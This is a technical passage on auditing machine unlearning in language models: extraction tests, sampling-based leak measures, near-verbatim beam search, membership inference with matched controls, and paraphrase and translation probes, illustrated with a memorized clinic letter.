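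Cooper and colleagues varied the length of the prefix, the text before the suffix, from 25 to 800 tokens. Longer prefixes brought out more text from books in the training data, with diminishing gains. Even with longer prefixes, the model reproduced none of a novel published after its training except the copyright notice, so a long prefix doesn't by itself make a model reproduce unseen text. If the clinic letter was on a page with a header and a menu, the tester should try including them in the prompt.

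Unrelated text before the prefix can also change the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of a 32-token suffix in each of 50,000 passages of web text when the model saw the prefix alone, after a related document, and after an unrelated document. They counted a suffix as exposed if its probability was above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. Adding a document moved some suffixes below this threshold and, less often, moved others above it. Almost all the changes involved suffixes already close to the threshold, and there were fewer changes with 128-token prefixes than with 32-token ones.

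The threshold is low enough that some of these suffixes may be predictable boilerplate rather than memorized text. For a strongly memorized letter, the preceding text probably matters little. After an edit, though, the suffix may well be close to the tester's threshold, and then a single prompt isn't enough.

### Computing the probability directly

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can run the whole passage through it once and record the probability of each correct token, given the true text before it. This is called *teacher forcing*. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens gives the generation probability, and takes about as much computation as one greedy continuation. Cooper and colleagues call a suffix extractable if this probability is at least 0.001, a deliberately cautious threshold for practical extraction. Membership inference covers the lower probabilities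 that can still show memorization.

Greedy decoding can miss text that a model has memorized. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the opening of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book and had a probability of 14.8%, compared with 14.3% for the exact text. A greedy test that requires an exact match would count the sentence as not memorized, even though the model would complete it word for word in about one of every seven samples.

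The sampling rule affects these numbers. Both studies use *top-k* sampling with k = 40, in which the model can choose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If an edit pushes one correct token down to rank 41, the probability of generating the entire suffix becomes exactly zero, even if the other 49 tokens are nearly certain. That zero is accurate for what a user with those settings can see. To find out what the model still holds, the tester should use the probabilities without the top-k cut-off and keep the 50 separate values as well as their product.

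### How many samples are enough

If a suffix has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% chance of getting the passage at least once takes about 3/p tries, or about 3,000 at p = 0.001. It would take about 580 tries for the model with 0.9 on every token and about 4,900 for the one with the blocked first token.

The formula also shows that if 3,000 samples don't contain the suffix, its probability is very likely below 0.001, but it could be 0.0005 or 10⁻²⁰. In one analysis by Cooper and colleagues, the highest probability threshold they use for memorization is 10⁻²¹. They calculate that someone making a thousand tries per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing a text with that probability. They reasonably object to calling such a text extractable, though teacher forcing would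 detect it in one pass.

So a tester who has the probabilities and cares about one exact text has little reason to sample. Sampling is more useful when many different outputs would count as a leak. A model can reveal the patient's diagnosis in thousands of sentences, and nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a measure for this case. Their prompts are questions about the forget set and not prefixes. The model answers each question k times, and a scoring method gives each answer a value S between 0 and 1 for how much of the correct answer it contains. Then

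leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

This is the score of the most revealing of k answers, averaged over random draws. To estimate it, they generate 200 answers per question and work out the average maximum over all possible subsets of k. If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and c of n answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 leaks among 200 answers, leak@1 is 0.02 and leak@128 is 0.98. A model that looks safe to someone who asks once may be almost certain to give the answer to someone who asks 128 times.

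On TOFU, they used a separate language model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows some of their results for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights that was supposed to forget 20 of the 200 fictitious authors. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimization problems. RULE is their method, which repeatedly samples answers during editing and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Here they combined it with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

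| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the retrained model, which never saw the 20 authors, still gave a correct answer at least once in 128 tries for about 62% of the questions. A model can evidently guess the answers to some of them. At every k, NPO leaks more than the retrained model, but BLUR-NPO leaks less, so its scores are no evidence that it kept anything.

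One of the paper's examples from MUSE shows the problem. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, the models edited with NPO and BLUR-NPO produced irrelevant text. In the most revealing of 64 samples, both gave 669, as did the retrained model, which had never seen the article.

The result for RULE, presented as nearly leak-free, looks like over-unlearning. A model with no information about the authors would produce the right answers far more often than 4% of the time in 128 tries. Perhaps the edited model no longer makes serious attempts at these questions. If it does attempt them and avoids the correct answers this reliably, it must have some information about which answers are correct.

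A large k is therefore useful only if the edited model is compared with a reference model. If the patient's drug appears in 4% of the edited model's answers, there is a 99% chance that it will appear at least once in 128 answers, but the chance is the same for a reference model with the same 4% rate.

The sampling settings also have to match. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which makes improbable tokens more or less likely, and *top-p*, which restricts each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but it rose clearly when top-p was 1, even at a low temperature. One would expect this if the first token of the answer is improbable, because a top-p of 0.2 usually leaves only the few most probable tokens. If the answer's first token is excluded,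 drawing more samples won't produce the answer.

### Near-verbatim copies

The usual way to allow for small differences is *Levenshtein distance*, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. In their beam-search paper, Cooper and colleagues accept a distance of up to five for a 50-token suffix.

Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so checking for a near-verbatim match only requires comparing it with the true suffix. Calculating the probability of a near-verbatim match is much harder, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every text within five changes of the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000, replacing up to two tokens already gives more than 10¹² texts. Sampling avoids listing them all, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 samples to measure a near-verbatim probability of 0.001 reliably.

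Their alternative is a modified *beam search*:

1. Start with the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations and drop the others.
3. Extend each of the 20 in the same way, keep the best 20 of the results, and repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long. At the last step, keep all of them, up to 800.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five changes of the true suffix.

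The sum is a lower bound, since the search may have dropped some qualifying texts. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. It works for memorized text because a continuation with a total probability of at least 0.001 has to stay close to the model's first choices. Any token other than the first choice has a probability of at most one half, so a continuation that departs from the first choice ten times can't reach 0.001. For the *Gatsby* sentence that Llama 1 13B wrote verbatim 14.3% of the time, the near-verbatim total is at least 71.6%.

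The table gives the shares of 13,390 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* that three sizes of Llama 2 could reproduce, by each standard.

| Standard | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, exact | 0.47% | 0.79% | 7.24% |
| Probability of at least 0.001, exact | 1.21% | 2.46% | 20.91% |
| Probability of at least 0.001, up to five changes | 1.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |

For the largest model, greedy decoding with exact matching finds less than a quarter of what the near-verbatim search finds. Looser standards could produce false positives, so Cooper and colleagues ran the same tests on 10,457 passages from a book that was not in the training data. None met any of the three standards.

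For one *Gatsby* passage, the 70B model has a zero probability of producing the exact text but an 86.3% probability of producing a near-verbatim version. The researchers' reference copy has a typing error, "whe Daisy" for "when Daisy", which the model corrects, so it never produces the exact string. A tester with a faulty copy of the clinic letter could also get a probability of zero for the exact text. So could a developer whose edit only made the model replace one word of the letter with a synonym.

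It's hard to predict how much exact matching will miss. For OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia, the exact text contributed 0.03% or less of the near-verbatim total in half of the extractable passages. The median was 62% for Pythia 12B, another open model, on Enron emails. Studies of edited models would benefit from reporting both exact and near-verbatim matches, as *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) does for edited versions of OLMo 2. That paper counts a sequence that passes only the loose test as partial memorization, which the edit should also have removed.

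Beam search can also fail on edited models. If the first token of the suffix has a probability of 0.001 and 20 other tokens are more likely, the search drops the correct continuation at the first step and never reaches the 49 nearly certain tokens that follow. Cooper and colleagues designed the method to find text that a model readily produces, but blocking a token makes the passage hard to produce. The tester therefore still has to move the starting point along the passage.

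In the clinic letter, a drug's name may take up only three or four tokens, so a near-verbatim continuation, which allows five changes, can name the wrong drug. Such a continuation would be good evidence that the model still holds the letter's wording, but the patient would probably mind it much less than a rough paraphrase that names the right drug.

### Long output from closed models

Many commercial models give users text but no usable probabilities, and their developers don't disclose the training data. A tester then has only the output to go on, and has to decide when it is similar enough to a source to count as a reproduction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use this rule for books:

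1. Find the longest run of words that occurs in both the output and the book. Then search the remaining text on either side of it in the same way, until there are no more matches.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two unmatched words separate them in each text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. Discard anything that is still shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs again, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three. Discard anything shorter than 100 words.
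4. Add up the matched words and divide by the length of the book.

In one passage from *Frankenstein*, small differences had split the text into several fragments, each too short to count alone, and the rule joined them into a single block of 141 matched words. The words in the gaps don't count towards the total, and neither do passages that appear in the wrong order. Ahmed and colleagues accept that they will miss some copying this way because, without knowing what was in the training data, they need matches so long that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation.

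The rule doesn't work for short passages. The whole clinic letter is about 75 words long, so a model could recite every word and score zero. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier research accepted exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, as strong evidence of memorization. The letter's suffix is just long enough to meet that standard, so the model would have to get every token right.

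## Membership inference and matched controls

An edited model may never write out the clinic letter but still give it a higher probability than letters that weren't in its training data. *Membership inference* uses such differences to guess whether a text was in the training data. It needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used on most commercial chatbots, but it can detect differences too small to affect the model's output.

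Every test of this kind computes a simple score for the passage and then checks whether the score is unusual. The check is difficult because it requires knowing what the passage would score on a model that was never trained on it.

### Turning probabilities into a score

The simplest score is the *loss*, the average negative log-probability of the T tokens in a text:

loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

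Training lowers a model's loss on its training text, so a low loss on a passage suggests that the model was trained on it. But the loss is also low for text that is easy to predict, such as a clinic's standard closing paragraph.

*Min-K%* tries to get around this by looking only at the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If E is the set of those tokens, the score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens), summed over the tokens in E

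The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens, such as the name of a rare drug, that the model gives a very low probability, and a memorized text contains fewer.

This can give a misleading result on an edited model, because the least probable tokens may be the ones that the edit suppressed. In the earlier example of a 50-token suffix, 45 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the edit has pushed the other five down to 0.001. With k = 10, Min-K% uses only those five and returns log 0.001, or −6.9. A letter that the model never saw could easily get the same score. The ordinary loss is 0.70, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.5. A loss that low would be remarkable for an unseen letter. Computing both scores takes almost no extra work.

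*Min-K%++* also adjusts for how predictable each position is. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use it to evaluate edited models. Each token gets the score

s_t = (log p(x_t | earlier tokens) − μ_t) / σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens, weighted by those same probabilities. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first scores +0.33 and the second −3. The score for the text is the average of the lowest k% of the s_t.

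### The conformal test

A loss of 0.70 means little until we know what similar letters score. Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a *conformal test*, which works as follows:

1. Collect N matched controls. They should come from the same kind of source as the passage, with the same format and length, and the model must not have trained on them or on near-copies of them.
2. Fix the prompt, the score and the acceptable rate of false alarms before looking at any results.
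3. Compute the score for the passage and for every control, with higher scores meaning that the model produces the text more easily.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1).
5. If p is no greater than the chosen rate, claim that the model memorized the passage. Otherwise make no claim.

As with planted numbers, if the model was never trained on the passage, the passage's score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top K is K/(N + 1). The random draw guarantees this equal likelihood for planted numbers, but for a real passage the tester has to assume *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the passage with any control would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged.

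It's easy to violate this condition by accident. If someone scores 5,001 letters that the model was not trained on, picks the one with the highest score, and tests it against the other 5,000, the p-value will always be 1/5,001. A milder form of this problem can arise in a real complaint. If someone noticed the letter because the model reproduced it, its score influenced its selection. That matters if the model could reproduce it only because the clinic uses a standard template, so the controls should follow the same template.

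With N controls, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/(N + 1). For 5,000 controls this is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. The test uses only the ranking, so the p-value can't go lower even if the passage is a billion times as probable as the most probable control. No passage could meet a stricter cut-off, so certifying a lower rate of false alarms requires more controls. A clinic that can supply 99 suitable letters can certify a rate as low as 1%.

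Even the 0.02% false-alarm rate is an average over all the control sets the tester might have drawn. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, at the strictest cut-off, the true rate is 0.02% or lower for only 63% of these sets, though it is below 0.1% for 99.3% of them.

Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A tester who tries 31 starting points in the letter and reports only the most striking result gives the letter 31 chances to look memorized. The tester can correct for this by using the best of the 31 results as the letter's score and scoring every control the same way, also from 31 starting points.

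Controls also show that a successful prompt search proves little about memorization. Cooper and colleagues adapted a method that counts a sentence as memorized if the search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. On Llama 2 13B, the search found such a prompt for Wayne Gretzky's line about missing 100% of the shots you don't take. It also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

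### Results on Wikipedia and on books

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated after the training cut-off. Each passage had a 50-token prefix. With greedy decoding and a 10-token suffix, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but the false-alarm rate certified using the controls was 1.84%. With a 50-token suffix, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Even 0.04% is an overestimate, because the one control that the model completed contained text from before the cut-off.

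Generation probabilities allow a finer comparison than greedy output. To keep false alarms to 0.1%, a passage must have a higher probability than the fifth-highest control. For 10-token suffixes, that control had a probability of 0.95, so a training passage counted as memorized only if its suffix had a probability above 0.95. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold was 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. After subtracting the expected false alarms, 1.06% of the training passages counted as memorized on the short suffixes and 2.64% on the long ones. The model reproduces long suffixes less often, but when it gives one a relatively high probability, there are few explanations other than memorization.

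A test of a single book measures how much of that text the model memorized, so there is no random sample and no false-alarm rate to certify. Cooper and colleagues compared each book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. They first removed quotations of older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They then scored overlapping windows of both books, as in their earlier work on books, and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold.

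The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The table shows how much of each book was covered by suffixes above that book's threshold, and how much by suffixes at least 100,000 times above it.

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Above the threshold | 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
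| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | effectively none | effectively none |

Each threshold depends on a single control book, and another novel by Dan Brown might contain a more predictable sentence. But the second column of percentages shows that most of the memorized text would still meet a much higher threshold.

Very little of this text would appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues count text as extractable if it has a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 queries. By that measure, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% including near-verbatim copies. Sampling each suffix 100,000 times and looking for exact matches would miss about four fifths of what the model memorized.

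### When the question is removal

The conformal test limits the risk of wrongly claiming that a model memorized a passage. It doesn't limit the risk of missing a memorized passage, which matters more when checking an edit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test flagged fewer than 3% of the 5,000 Wikipedia passages, all of which were in the training data. The rest may have left little trace, or a trace that this score doesn't detect.

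A p-value of 0.4 for the clinic letter in the edited model is weak evidence of removal. The evidence is stronger if the same test gave p = 1/5,001 before the edit, but the edit may still have lowered the probabilities of just enough tokens to bring the total into the ordinary range.

A poor test can also make a passage look removed when it hasn't been. With nine controls, p can't fall below 10%, so every edit passes at a 5% cut-off. Contaminated controls can also hide memorization. When Cooper and colleagues removed 12 passages that contained pre-cut-off text from their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, the share of training passages that counted as memorized at the strictest level rose from 0.44% to 3.06%. They say contamination makes the test conservative, which is right if the aim is to avoid false claims of memorization, but it also makes a failed removal more likely to pass.

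As with planted numbers, the test also has to look at the bottom of the ranking. If over-unlearning has made the letter less probable than every control, the one-sided test returns p = 1, which looks like a perfect result. A second p-value covers this case:

p_low = (1 + number of controls scoring at most as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

Doubling the smaller of the two p-values gives a two-sided test. With 5,000 controls, its lowest possible result is about 0.04%.

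The two-sided test needs a score that can distinguish improbable texts from each other, which is another reason to drop the top-k cut-off. With k = 40, 89.6% of the 50-token Wikipedia controls had a probability of exactly zero, and a suppressed letter would get the same score.

An outsider who already has a copy of the letter could infer from an abnormally low score that a developer tried to remove it, but such a score doesn't mean that anyone can recover the letter's wording.

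Reisizadeh and colleagues report what may be an extreme case. They measured Min-K%++ with k = 40 on TOFU, using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. The original model scored −1.8 on the forget set, and four existing editing methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. Their own method, PARS, which trains the model to keep its hidden states from revealing the forget set, scored −104.6. They treat a lower score as better, so they present this as a success.

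The appropriate target is the score of a model retrained without the 20 authors, which the paper doesn't report, but we can estimate it roughly. If the tokens of a long text occurred as often as the model's probabilities imply, the s_t would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lowest 40% could not average less than −√1.5, or about −1.2. Real text fits a model less well than that, and a retrained model would fit the text about these authors less well than the original did, so a score a few points below zero would be unsurprising. A score of −104.6 requires the model to assign almost no probability to many of the actual tokens, and it's hard to see why leaving 20 authors out of the training data would cause that.

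Showing that the 20 authors stand out also requires scoring invented authors the edited model never saw. If both groups get similar scores, the edit has distorted the model's predictions for this whole kind of text, and the score doesn't reveal which authors the model was meant to forget.

The MUSE benchmark uses a retrained model directly. Its privacy-leakage score starts from the *AUC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen text from another. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score doesn't separate the groups. MUSE compares the forget set with held-out texts that no model trained on, using Min-K%, and calculates

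privacy leakage = (AUC_edited − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

In MUSE's convention, a high AUC means the forget set looks less familiar to the model than the held-out texts. Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5. If an edited model still scores every forgotten text as more familiar than every held-out one, its AUC is 0 and its leakage is −100%. If it scores them all as less familiar, its leakage is +100%. The target is zero, so the measure penalizes both incomplete removal and excessive suppression. Measuring leakage relative to the retrained model's AUC also adjusts for differences between the two groups that training didn't cause.

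This score has a serious flaw when applied to a single passage. If an edit leaves half of the texts looking more familiar than every held-out text and the other half looking less familiar than all of them, the AUC is 0.5 and the leakage is zero, even though each text would fail a two-sided test.

### Controls that don't match

Most studies of membership inference can only guess how often a text appeared in a model's training data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies using a search index of the public training data for the OLMo 2 and Pythia models. The test sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six well-known novels. Nik Khah made most of the controls by replacing one word in a sentence with a near-synonym and checking that the result appeared nowhere in the data.

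On these sentences, the loss test gave an AUC of 0.60 (1 would be perfect separation) for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. Sentences with more copies weren't easier to detect, at least up to a thousand copies. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, and the differences were within the noise. It was 0.83 for 12 famous lines, such as the openings of novels, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

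Nik Khah then kept the same 12 lines and replaced the controls with newly composed prose in a different style. The AUC rose to 0.94. The model and the lines were the same, so the increase came entirely from the difference in style.

Even the carefully made controls had a flaw. In over 90% of pairs, the original sentence had a lower loss than its one-word edit, by about 0.4 per token, which makes a 15-token original roughly 400 times as probable as its edit. The gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so it can't be a measure of memory. It arises because authors choose words that fit, and a substitute usually fits a little less well.

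Real letters that the same clinic wrote after the model's training would be much better controls for the clinic letter than copies of it with "epilepsy" changed to "asthma" and the drug changed to match. Nik Khah's result suggests that using such copies would make the letter look memorized even in a model that never saw it. The clinic has the later letters, but an outside tester probably can't get them, and using them means handling other patients' records.

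Nik Khah also scored each sentence with both an OLMo 2 and a Pythia model, to avoid comparing different sentences. The two families were trained on different data, so a sentence may be common in one collection and rare in the other. If training on more copies lowers the loss, the family trained on more copies of a sentence should give it the lower loss. Among sentences from the same book, this held only very weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for models of about 7 billion weights and −0.07 for larger ones (−1 would be a perfect relation). The larger models ran at lower numerical precision, which may have hidden part of the effect.

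These results suggest that a typical sentence from a typical web page would be hard to detect. The clinic letter isn't typical, since the model recited it before the edit. But an edit may leave only a faint trace of the letter, and the results suggest that a score based on loss would often miss it.

### Testing one example against many models

Matched controls answer the question "what would an unseen text score?" with other texts. A *likelihood-ratio test* uses the same text and other models. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, train many reference models, some with the example in question and some without it. They edit the models in the first group to remove the example along with some other data, and edit those in the second group to remove only the other data. The scores that the two groups give the example form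 two distributions, and the test calculates

Λ = p(observed score | trained with the example, then edited to remove it) / p(observed score | never trained on the example, then edited to remove other data)

If Λ is well above 1, the example was probably in the training data. The test works for both unusually high and unusually low scores without adjustment. If the editing method tends to make the scores of removed examples abnormally low, low scores are more common in the first group, so a low score raises Λ.

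A second ratio, Ψ, compares the edited models with unedited models that never trained on the example. The two ratios can give very different results. For example, one method deletes the smallest weights of an image classifier and then trains it briefly on the data to keep. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test based on Λ identified only 1.4% of the removed images, but the test based on Ψ identified 23.3%. The edit mostly hid which images it had removed, but the edited models were easy to distinguish from retrained ones. Λ is closer to what removal requires, because the general side effects of editing appear in both groups of models it compares and largely cancel out.

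Naderloui and colleagues also show that averages hide the worst cases. Some examples are harder to remove than others, so they used a standard membership test to find the images that a classifier had memorized most strongly. With one version of gradient ascent, their own test identified 7% of the removed images when the forget set was random, again at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the forget set mixed strongly and weakly memorized images, it identified 22.75% of the strongly memorized ones. They suspect that editing methods average their updates over a batch of examples, and that the average is too weak for the examples that need the strongest update, which would include the clinic letter.

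The usual summary figures didn't reveal this. Another method, Scrub, came almost equally close to retraining in its accuracy on the images to forget, with a gap of 7.5 percentage points compared with 7.75, but the test identified only 8.5% of the strongly memorized images after Scrub. The AUC can be just as misleading. If a test identifies one removed text in 50 with certainty and guesses on the rest, its AUC is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing alone, even though the edit has failed completely for the person who wrote or is described in that one text.

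Editing also hurt the models' accuracy on some of the data they were supposed to keep. The edited classifiers were at least 94% accurate on the kept data as a whole, but they averaged only 65% on its strongly memorized images, compared with 96% for a retrained classifier.

Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia 70M and GPT-2 small, and removed memorized seven-token sequences from them. Their test identified up to 54% of the removed sequences at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They trained 90 reference models for their image experiments, which is practical only when each model takes little compute to train.

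Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, argue that a test that takes more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning. They also argue that a yes-or-no answer doesn't suit an edit that may have removed only part of an example's influence. Tests that use less compute and train only on other data tend to misclassify easily predicted examples as members, and so report incomplete removal when removal was complete.

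Their alternative places each example on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, the model responds as the original did, and at 0 it responds like a model that never saw the example. They estimate the points between by interpolating between the original model and as few as one reference model. This is a useful way to describe partial removal, but the scale stops at 0. A response far below that of any model that never saw the example would get the same score as complete unlearning. (Wang and colleagues do discuss "over-unlearning", but they mean damage to the data that the model should keep.)

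### Comparing the models before and after the edit

Someone with access to both the original and the edited model can learn more than from either one alone. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* that the two versions differ because of the deleted data, so comparing them can reveal which data the developer deleted and sometimes what it contained.

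This applies even when the removal is perfect. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, trained a classifier to sort examples into removed, kept and never seen, using only the outputs of the two versions. In one experiment on images, it was right 95.6% of the time. That experiment used a form of exact retraining that splits the data among several models and retrains only the ones that saw the deleted examples.

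The people whose data stays in the model may also become more exposed. Fu and colleagues ran a standard membership test on an image classifier before and after retraining it without some of its data. The share of kept images that the test correctly identified as training data rose from 80% to 91%. These figures don't include false alarms, so part of the rise could come from the test labeling more images as training data in general.

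*TRACE* (2026) reports that access to the weights of both versions of a language model was enough to reconstruct most of the removed texts in experiments on TOFU and MUSE.

Anyone who knows the opening words of the clinic letter can already get the original model to reproduce it. Access to both versions of the model also lets someone find the letter without knowing beforehand that it existed. A developer can reduce this risk by restricting access to the original, but if its weights were ever public, other people may have copies.

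The developer has both versions and can make the same comparison to check the edit. If the edit lowered the letter's log-probability by 40 and that of similar unseen letters by 1, it was at least selective. But the size of the drop doesn't show whether the edit lowered the letter's log-probability too much or too little. To determine that, the developer still needs to know what log-probability a model that never saw the letter would assign to it.

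## Paraphrase, translation and indirect questions

Completion tests and membership inference both measure how well an edited model predicts the exact wording of the clinic letter. A model can predict that wording poorly and still answer "epilepsy" when someone asks, in English or German, what illness the patient has. To detect this, a tester needs different prompts and a different scoring method.

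### Wording and content

The *wording* of a passage is its sequence of words, and near-verbatim copies count as the same wording. Its *content* is what a reader learns from it, however it is phrased. The content of the letter is that this patient has epilepsy and takes lamotrigine. In the table, "gone" means that the edited model does no better than one that never saw the letter.

| After the edit | Copyright claim | Privacy claim | Safety claim |
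|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and content both remain | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Wording remains, answers about the content are gone | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Wording gone, content remains | Usually no failure | Failure | Failure |
| Wording and content both gone | No failure | No failure | No failure |

The case in the second row can arise if a developer trains the model to refuse questions about the patient but never tests whether it still continues the letter. The model won't name the diagnosis when asked, but anyone who reads the continuation learns it.

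In the third row, the copyright owner usually has no complaint because copyright protects how an author expresses something, not the facts themselves. But it also covers translations and sometimes a novel's characters. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) say that privacy requests call for a model that behaves as if the exact data had never been in its training set, while copyright and safety requests call for erasing everything a model could derive from the data, perhaps even an author's style. The broader standard seems right for safety, but for copyright it demands much more than the test Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to use, which is whether someone can extract the work.

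### Building the probes

The simplest test is to reword the prefix. If the letter says that the patient "attended our clinic on 3 March", the tester changes this to "came to see us on 3 March" and checks whether the model still continues with the diagnosis. This catches edits that only changed how the model continues the exact original opening.

Questions about the content take more preparation. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, built 72,000 of them from Wikipedia articles on recent events:

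1. Break the text into single facts, each with a short answer and the sentence that supports it.
2. Pair each fact with a similar one that the model should keep. They pair facts about Hurricane Helene, for example, with the same kind of facts about Hurricane Milton.
3. For each fact, write one core question and three rewordings that have the same answer.
4. Translate the questions into nine other languages, giving the translator (a language model) both the fact and the English question. Without the fact, "which city" might become "where", and then the name of a country would also be a correct answer.
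5. Have a model translate each question back into English without seeing the original. Compare the two, and redo the translation if they differ in meaning.

A second model then reviewed every translation, and people checked samples of 100. Shao and colleagues average the score over all four versions of a question because a wrong answer to one version is weak evidence of forgetting.

Other studies check their translations differently. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) accepted any question whose back-translation had a similarity of at least 0.4 to the original, and 279 of 280 passed. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), bilingual reviewers read 400 examples per language and approved between 93% and 99% of them. If a translator leaves the patient's name in Latin letters in an Arabic question, the name comes back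 intact in the back-translation, so that check can't show whether the model would recognize the name in Arabic script.

Answering a *multi-step* question requires a fact from the passage that the question doesn't ask for directly. For example, to say which organ the patient's illness affects, the model has to recall that the patient has epilepsy and then answer "the brain". That answer reveals less than the diagnosis would, since many illnesses affect the brain, and it's easier to guess. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) first ask the unedited model what it knows and build their questions from its answers, so they don't test facts it never had. They also replace names with aliases (other ways of referring to the same person or thing). *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks mostly used chains, in which each answer leads to the next, and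 adds questions with other logical structures.

### Deciding whether an answer reveals anything

Counting shared words works badly for these probes. As in the earlier asthma example, ROUGE-L can give a high score to an answer with the wrong illness and drug, and a correct answer in German may share no words with the English letter.

*Entailment scoring* instead compares meanings, using a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a multilingual classifier to test whether the model's answer and the correct answer imply each other. Native speakers checked the classifier's predictions on 50 examples per language. If the correct answer is "She has epilepsy", then "Sie hat Epilepsie" should pass this test and "She has asthma" should fail.

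Implication in both directions is too strict a test for a long answer. If the model gives only the diagnosis, its answer doesn't imply the drug, but the patient would still call it a leak. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to split the correct answer into separate facts and judge whether the output reveals each one fully, partly or not at all. On 192 facts, the judge's ratings matched a human rater's 82% of the time. It found some disclosure less often than the human did, by about 11 percentage points, so it probably misses some partial leaks. Judges can also overestimate leakage. The one that Gupta and colleagues used gave a leakage score of 0.74 out of 1 to an answer that described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. With only one letter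 to test, it's feasible to have people read the answers.

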